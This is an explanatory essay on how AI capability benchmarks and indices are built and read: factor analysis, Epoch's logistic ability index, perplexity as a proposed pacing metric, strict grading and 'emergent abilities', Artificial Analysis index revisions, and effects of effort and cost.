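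## Whether scores on separate skills reveal a general ability

Checking every result against real research is slow and expensive, so it would be very useful if cheap tests of separate skills could predict how a system does on a whole job. This is plausible because AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the skills look unrelated. Narrow tests may together measure something general, much as a pupil's marks in French, arithmetic and geography help to predict their mark in history.

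### One factor or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects rose together. Spearman explained this by a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity that affects all of them. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, splits each score into a shared part and a part specific to the test. After rescaling every test so that its scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the score of system $m$ on test $b$ is

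$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + e_{mb} .$$

Here $g_m$ is the system's general ability, on the same kind of scale. The test's *loading*, $\lambda_b$, is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $e_{mb}$ is everything else, including special skills and luck. If $e_{mb}$ is unrelated from one test to the next, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. An analyst looks for loadings that reproduce all the correlations at once. If one factor can't reproduce them, for instance because coding tests correlate with each other more closely than the product of their loadings, the analyst adds another factor.

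Studies of AI systems have found different numbers of factors. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in performance, using data from two leaderboards, the larger of which covered more than a thousand models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components using principal components analysis, a related method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger component as roughly general ability. The other is "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

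These results can all be right, because the number of factors depends on which systems and tests go into the analysis. Suppose two tests depend equally on general ability, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ among the systems, and each also depends on a separate skill with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The correlation between the tests is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2} .$$

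In a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest, general ability might vary three times as much as the separate skills, which gives a correlation of 0.9 between test scores. Among the leading models of a single season, it might vary only half as much as the separate skills, and the correlation on the same tests falls to 0.2. A wide sample therefore makes one factor look dominant, but a buyer choosing between this season's best models is comparing a narrow range.

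The choice of tests matters because the analysis can find a factor only if several tests share it. An analysis of twenty tests may find a vision factor if six of them test vision, but if only one does, whatever is peculiar to vision is left as unexplained variation in that test's scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so its general factor probably does too.

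### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI bases its composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a method developed by Ho and colleagues. Their main difficulty was that few models had scores on the same benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing.

They gave each model one ability value, $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. A logistic curve joins the three:

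$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the items are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets a model solve most of them, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score $s$ implies:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1-s} .$$

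Suppose system A has taken only an easy test and scored 88%, while system B has taken only a hard one and scored 40%. A third system, L, has taken both. To simplify the arithmetic, assume both tests have a slope of 2 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| System | Test | Score | Ability minus difficulty | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Easy | 73% | +0.5 | L's ability is 0.5 |
| L | Hard | 12% | −1.0 | The hard test's difficulty is 1.5 |
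| A | Easy | 88% | +1.0 | A's ability is 1.0 |
| B | Hard | 40% | −0.2 | B's ability is 1.3 |

B ranks above A, although B's score is less than half of A's. The model also predicts that A would score 27% on the hard test and B 93% on the easy one, so an evaluator could check the ranking by giving each the test it has not taken.

The comparison depends entirely on L. If L's developer had trained it heavily on the subject of the hard test, that test would look easier than it is, and B would look less able than it is. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only models with scores on at least four benchmarks and fitting all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the link between tests doesn't depend on a single model.

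High scores are also a poor basis for estimating ability. On the easy test, a rise from 50% to 54% adds less than 0.1 to a system's estimated ability, but a rise from 95% to 99% adds about 0.8. If a system took only this test and scored near 100%, a few errors in the answer key could therefore change its estimated ability a lot.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test based on Winograd schemas, at 0, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI stretches and shifts these values for its public index. In the data behind its chart of the frontier trend, OpenAI's o1 has 142.7 points and its successor o3 has 147.1. A model with 140 points can't meaningfully be called twice as able as one with 70. Even treating two five-point gains as equally large assumes that scores follow a logistic curve.

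### How well one number works

One ability value per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Ho and colleagues also compared the ability values with METR's time horizons. The values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, while GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75% and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath alone accounted for 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models. A mixture of tests, many of them short questions, therefore predicts fairly well how long a task an agent can finish, and usually better than a single test does.

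The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models have both higher ability values and longer horizons, so a model's release date would also predict its horizon fairly well. A better test would compare models released at about the same time.

The prediction errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its ability value predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below the prediction, while Gemini models scored above it. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google more for images.

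### Why the pattern may not hold for the next model

Across countries, literacy rises with the number of refrigerators per household because both rise with wealth, but giving people refrigerators would not teach them to read. Scores on coding and chemistry may rise together across AI models for a similar reason. Developers usually make a new model larger, give it more data and improve its training in many subjects at once. The correlation would then reflect these combined changes, and it need not mean that a gain in one skill brings a gain in another within a single model.

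For a new model trained much like its predecessors, a few scores should still predict the rest well. They are least reliable for a model with unusual training. A small model trained mainly to break into computers could score modestly on a general index and still be dangerous, so a low index score is only weak evidence that a model lacks any particular ability.

### Uneven success on OpenAI's own research

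Agents' success rates inside OpenAI vary widely by type of work. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users.

This gap is compatible with a general factor. The Epoch index gives each benchmark its own difficulty, so a single ability value can produce a score of 79% on one and 25% on another. A one-factor account would be harder to defend if two equally able models had opposite strengths, as Claude and Gemini models do to some extent. But an overall value is of little use to a manager deciding which tasks to hand over. The two rates average 52%, yet a project that needs both kinds of work to succeed would succeed at most 25% of the time.

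The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

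In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so these success rates are little evidence of how well agents plan at that level.

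### The argument about gaps

Developers can train a model on anything they can score automatically. Progress may therefore be fastest on the skills that are easiest to measure, and a rising score does not necessarily predict progress on anything else.

Benchmarks can stop being a reliable guide to unmeasured skills even if scores keep rising at the same rate. Suppose general improvements add 10 points a year to every skill, and targeted training adds another 2 to the skills with benchmarks. The measured skills gain 12 points and the unmeasured ones 10, so benchmark scores roughly track both. If general improvements then slow to 4 points a year and developers make up the difference with 8 points of targeted training, benchmark scores still rise by 12 points a year, but the unmeasured skills gain only 4.

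The argument shows only that this is possible. Training on one skill can also improve others, and if that effect is large enough, the two kinds of skill would still improve together. The evidence so far is mixed. In Epoch AI's test of real work, even the two models that led its index fell short of the standard for an employee, so ranking high on the index did not guarantee work that Epoch could use.

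Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, like someone who looks for lost keys only under the street lamp. It listed the tasks involved in AI research so that, when a benchmark score rises, people can see which parts of the job the improvement does and doesn't cover.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did something similar for the whole US economy. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, sampled 10,288 of the tasks, and had GPT-5 match each to the fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Human annotators checked 90 matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

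The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks were similarly unbalanced across skills. They concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by how much the skill matters in it. Few tested dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues say this is largely because benchmark makers favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and check easily.

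These shares count tasks, so a large benchmark that few developers use counts for more than a small one that everybody reports. The study had only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, for example. The shares also show where tests are scarce, not where AI is weak. If one general ability drove performance everywhere, a lack of legal benchmarks would matter little.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence against that view. In their records of agents' work, agents did best on self-contained thinking and producing output, and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, even on simpler tasks. Finding information was one of the most heavily tested skills, so having many benchmarks had not been enough to make agents good at it.

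### Perplexity as a common yardstick

One way round the choice of benchmarks is to measure something that all language models learn to do. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

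$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right) .$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour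 well enough.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unseen data from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little test data and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

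Loss misses some gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

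This was central to the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan nevertheless offered to work with other developers on shared measures.

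Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve in ways that perplexity doesn't measure, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the same held for the leading private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a cap left developers with no other way to improve their models.

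Gaming a perplexity limit would also differ from gaming a benchmark, because the developer would want its model to look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, and they would prefer to combine it with other limits.

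Perplexity scores from different developers are hard to compare even if everyone is honest, because models split text into tokens differently, as Taylor and McCoy explain. Suppose two models both give the word "benchmark" a probability of one in 16. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but developers would also have to agree on which text to use.

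Pachocki says the proposal's weaknesses include the difficulty of comparing developers and its distance from evaluations that people can act on. Perplexity has no test items, so using it avoids the question of which skills to test, but this also means that a given value doesn't correspond to any known ability. A developer that wanted to stop just short of a model able to replace its researchers would still need a test of research ability to know which perplexity value to stop at.

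## How design choices change the apparent rate of progress

The slope of a benchmark, index or loss curve on a chart depends on how fast AI systems are improving, but also on the scale, grading, items and budget chosen for the measurement. Different choices can make the same improvement look like a jump, a steady rise or a standstill.

### Equal steps on an unequal scale

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. On an *equal-interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. A percentage score is only an ordinal measure of ability. Going from 40% to 50% takes as many extra right answers as going from 80% to 90%, but the second set of questions may be far harder, depending on how many the test's makers wrote at each level of difficulty.

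Suppose the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year. On the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use, three tests with a slope of 1.5 and difficulties of 0, 3 and 6 would give these scores:

| Year | Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 95% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | Over 99% | 82% | 5% |
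| 5 | 5 | Over 99% | 95% | 18% |

Anyone who saw only the easy test would think progress had stopped by the third year. The medium test shows a clear rise every year. The hard test shows almost no progress for three years and then a surge, with the score more than tripling in the last year.

Makers of a new benchmark usually look for items that the best models fail, so scores tend to start near the flat bottom of the curve. Steady progress would then produce a surge a year or two later.

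Apparent progress also depends on which score counts as zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI rescales such tests for its index so that guessing counts as zero. A rise from 40% to 55% then becomes a rise from 20% to 40%, which looks like a doubling.

An ability scale also depends on a design choice. In the example, ability rises by one unit every year only because of the assumed shape of the curve. An analyst could replace each ability value with 2 raised to that power and change the curve to match. The values for the five years would then be 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and steady progress would look exponential. Every predicted score would stay the same, so test results alone could not show which version was right.

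Epoch AI accepts that the absolute slope of its index has no meaning, but says a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This inference is valid only if the assumed curve fits old and new benchmarks equally well. METR's time horizon is measured in a real unit, human working time, but the same growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steepening curve on a linear one.

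### When only a perfect answer counts

Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number. A grader could give credit for each correct digit, or only for a number with all ten right. If errors are independent, the product rule gives the stricter score:

| Digits that are right | Numbers that are fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per digit rises by 15 points at each step. The first step adds about one point to the strict score, and the last adds 49.

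This arithmetic was central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The finding worried people concerned with safety, because nobody could use small models to forecast an ability that appeared only in large ones.

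In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied by regrading GPT-3's arithmetic. They counted how many changes would turn each answer into the correct one, and the jump in performance became a smooth improvement. Most of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two kinds of grading that give no credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models' performance by choosing a strict enough grading method.

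A small test makes such jumps look sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per digit gets about one number in a thousand fully right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests and found that the small models' arithmetic was poor but better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict grading could hide gradual gains. Later work suggests that strict grading explains many of the jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The pattern remained under gradual grading.

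Changing how a benchmark is graded also hasn't made its scores as easy to predict as might be expected. Another 2024 paper by Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered.

A jump in scores that comes from the grading can still matter in practice. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so a business may have no use for a model with 80% accuracy per digit but find one with 99% quite useful. Strict grading suits that business. A forecaster who wants early warning should look at the accuracy per digit, which was rising all along.

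Strict grading, which several current tests use, can make a small improvement look like a large one. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the top score, 33.2%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model could get that score by meeting 92% of them, and meeting 96% would raise it to about 59%. Failures probably cluster in the hardest tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

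Artificial Analysis publishes two kinds of score for AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office workflows in simulated business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for completed objectives, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows.

### The index that changed in October

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, it replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5 and reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

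The comparison uses the same two models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded the old scores four days before the change:

| Model | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

The extra nine points therefore come from the index and are not evidence that open-weight models fell further behind in October. The order of the models changed too. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) had just reported that the Chinese model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, but on the new index it was 11 points behind.

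Artificial Analysis moved about 30% of the index's weight to two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which gives agents research tasks to do by typing commands. It took that weight from three tests it dropped and a fourth whose weight it halved. Another 35% went to revised versions of existing tests, and the remaining 35% stayed where it was.

Three tests account for most of the new gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

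| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, and CritPt tests research-level physics. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has the same weight in both versions of the index. An index that gave that test more weight would show a smaller gap.

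Much of the gap is more likely due to harder items and different subjects than to Kimi's developer having tuned it to public tests, which would have inflated its score on the old index. Version 5 does make such tuning harder, because tests with private items or answers carry 60% of the weight, up from 45%. But Kimi lags most on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public. Terminal-Bench-Science is so new, however, that developers have had little time to train for it, so tuning to older tests could still explain some of the gap.

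The published weights also don't fully determine how much a test counts. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, graders compare models' work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because the test has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that without changing the published weight.

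The gap also depends on what counts as open. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had not yet released the model's weights when version 5 came out. The best models that people could already download scored 32, which put them 26 points behind. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A chart of downloadable models would show the gap falling by more than half that day, although no model had improved.

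An earlier update had a similar effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 55 and 43 on version 4.1, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12.

Joining the headline scores into one series would also hide progress at the top, because the best score was 60 in April, 60 in June and 58 at the end of October. Claude Fable 5, which led in June, scored only 50 when Artificial Analysis tested it on version 4.3 in September. Opus 5.5 later scored 58 on a minor revision of that version.

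### Removing the questions that leading models always solve

The new physics test shows how dropping easy items stretches the scale. CritPt v2 has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on those 40 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models would also solve all 30 easier questions, their scores on the full test would be

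$$\frac{30 + 0.72 \times 40}{70} = 84\%, \qquad \frac{30 + 0.45 \times 40}{70} = 69\% ,$$

a gap of only 15 points. For any two models that solve all 30, leaving those questions out multiplies the gap by 1.75 and keeps the order.

Scoring models only on the hard subset is sensible for comparing leading models but less useful for weaker ones. A model that solved 15 of the easier questions and none of the others would drop from 21% to zero, and would look no better than a model that couldn't do any physics. A chart that joined scores from the full test to scores from the hard subset would also show a sharp fall even if the models' abilities hadn't changed.

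### A separate index for tracking progress

Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. It uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability on one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart. Like Epoch AI's index, it depends on models that have scores on both old and new tests.

It makes sense to keep two indices because the tests that separate today's best models have to keep changing, while a scale for measuring progress has to stay fixed. The second index still relies on an assumed curve, and it can't correct for subjects that none of its tests cover.

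Measuring how far a model trails in time can give a very different impression from measuring the gap in points. EconoTimes reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level on the Progress Index previously associated with a closed American model, while it remained 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index. When the leaders are improving quickly, a model can be only a few months behind them and still trail by many points.

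### Effort and price

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring *effort* setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A rising line on such a chart can therefore reflect higher spending as well as better models.

A model's score can depend heavily on its effort setting. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same family, scores one point higher at maximum effort than Opus 5.5 does at low effort.

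Effort also affects scores more on the new index than on the old one. The difference between low and maximum effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Extra reasoning can't help a model much on questions it already gets right, so it can raise scores more on a harder test.

A chart of the best scores at any price would put Opus 5.5 three points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. But Sol scores 55 at $1.27 per task, so a buyer with about that much to spend would get a far higher score from Sol than from Opus 5.5 at low effort.

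Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. They also found that the price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. A chart of top scores can therefore overstate what a fixed budget buys, and it can also miss progress that makes an existing score cheaper to reach.

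Suppose the price of running Opus 5.5 fell tenfold in a year and nothing else changed. A chart of top scores would stay flat at 58, while a chart of this model's best score for about a dollar per task would rise from 35 to 58. Both charts would be accurate, but only the second would show why many more people might start using the model.

The cost per task also changes with the tests. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5. The tasks changed between versions, so a reader who compared the figures directly might wrongly conclude that the model had become more expensive.

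Harnesses also affect scores, though not always by much. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, a difference of one task out of 66. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Artificial Analysis's harness stops any command after 30 seconds unless the model runs it in the background. Some failures may therefore come from handling the time limit badly and have little to do with science.

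### Why rankings often survive

Benchmark publishers can reply that most users only want to know which model is better, and that the order of models is much more stable than their scores. There is good evidence for the second point. Models kept their order on new ImageNet pictures, and repairing FrontierMath raised scores without changing the ranking much. Artificial Analysis found that the order of models on AA-Briefcase stayed largely the same after it changed how it calculates Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 led both the old and the new Intelligence Index.

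Stretching or squeezing a single test's scale can't change how models rank on it, as long as higher scores stay higher. But if a ranking uses the average of several tests, rescaling those tests can change the order.

Suppose model A scores 90% and 40% on two tests, while model B scores 80% and 52%. B has the higher average, 66% to 65%. Now suppose the graders give credit only when two independent answers are both right, which squares each score. A gets 81% and 16%, and B gets 64% and 27%. A still leads on the first test and B on the second, but A now has the higher average, 48.5% to 45.5%.

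Changing the items or budgets can change how models rank even on a single test, because it changes what the models have to do. Rankings are also least stable among leading models with similar scores, which are the ones buyers examine most closely. On version 5, six models lead at least one of the nine tests, so the choice of weights strongly influences which model ranks first overall.

Even a stable ranking of models can't show how fast they are improving. If each new model beats the last, the order is the same whether the improvements are small or large.

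### Checking a claim that progress has sped up

To interpret a progress chart, readers need to know what one step on its scale means, whether near misses earn credit, and whether the test items and their weights stayed the same. They also need to know which models the chart includes, what harness and budget those models had, and how uncertain each point is.

These details matter for the claim in *METR Time Horizons*, made in early 2026, that METR's time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold before 2024. As a check, it noted that Epoch AI's index had also started rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

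The claim concerned the 50% horizon. One reader responded that the 80% horizon had risen quickly for a while but returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. The agreement with Epoch's index would also be weaker evidence if both measures relied on newer tests that happened to suit the reasoning models of the time.

The speed-up doesn't appear on other scales. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found almost only straight-line trends and no sign of a change of pace. One of its dimensions, much like METR's scale, rises with the logarithm of the time a person would need. But it used text-only questions without agents, and its difficulty ratings stopped at level 5, so it could have missed a speed-up among the strongest models or on longer tasks. METR's November update is consistent with the faster pace for work that a program can score.
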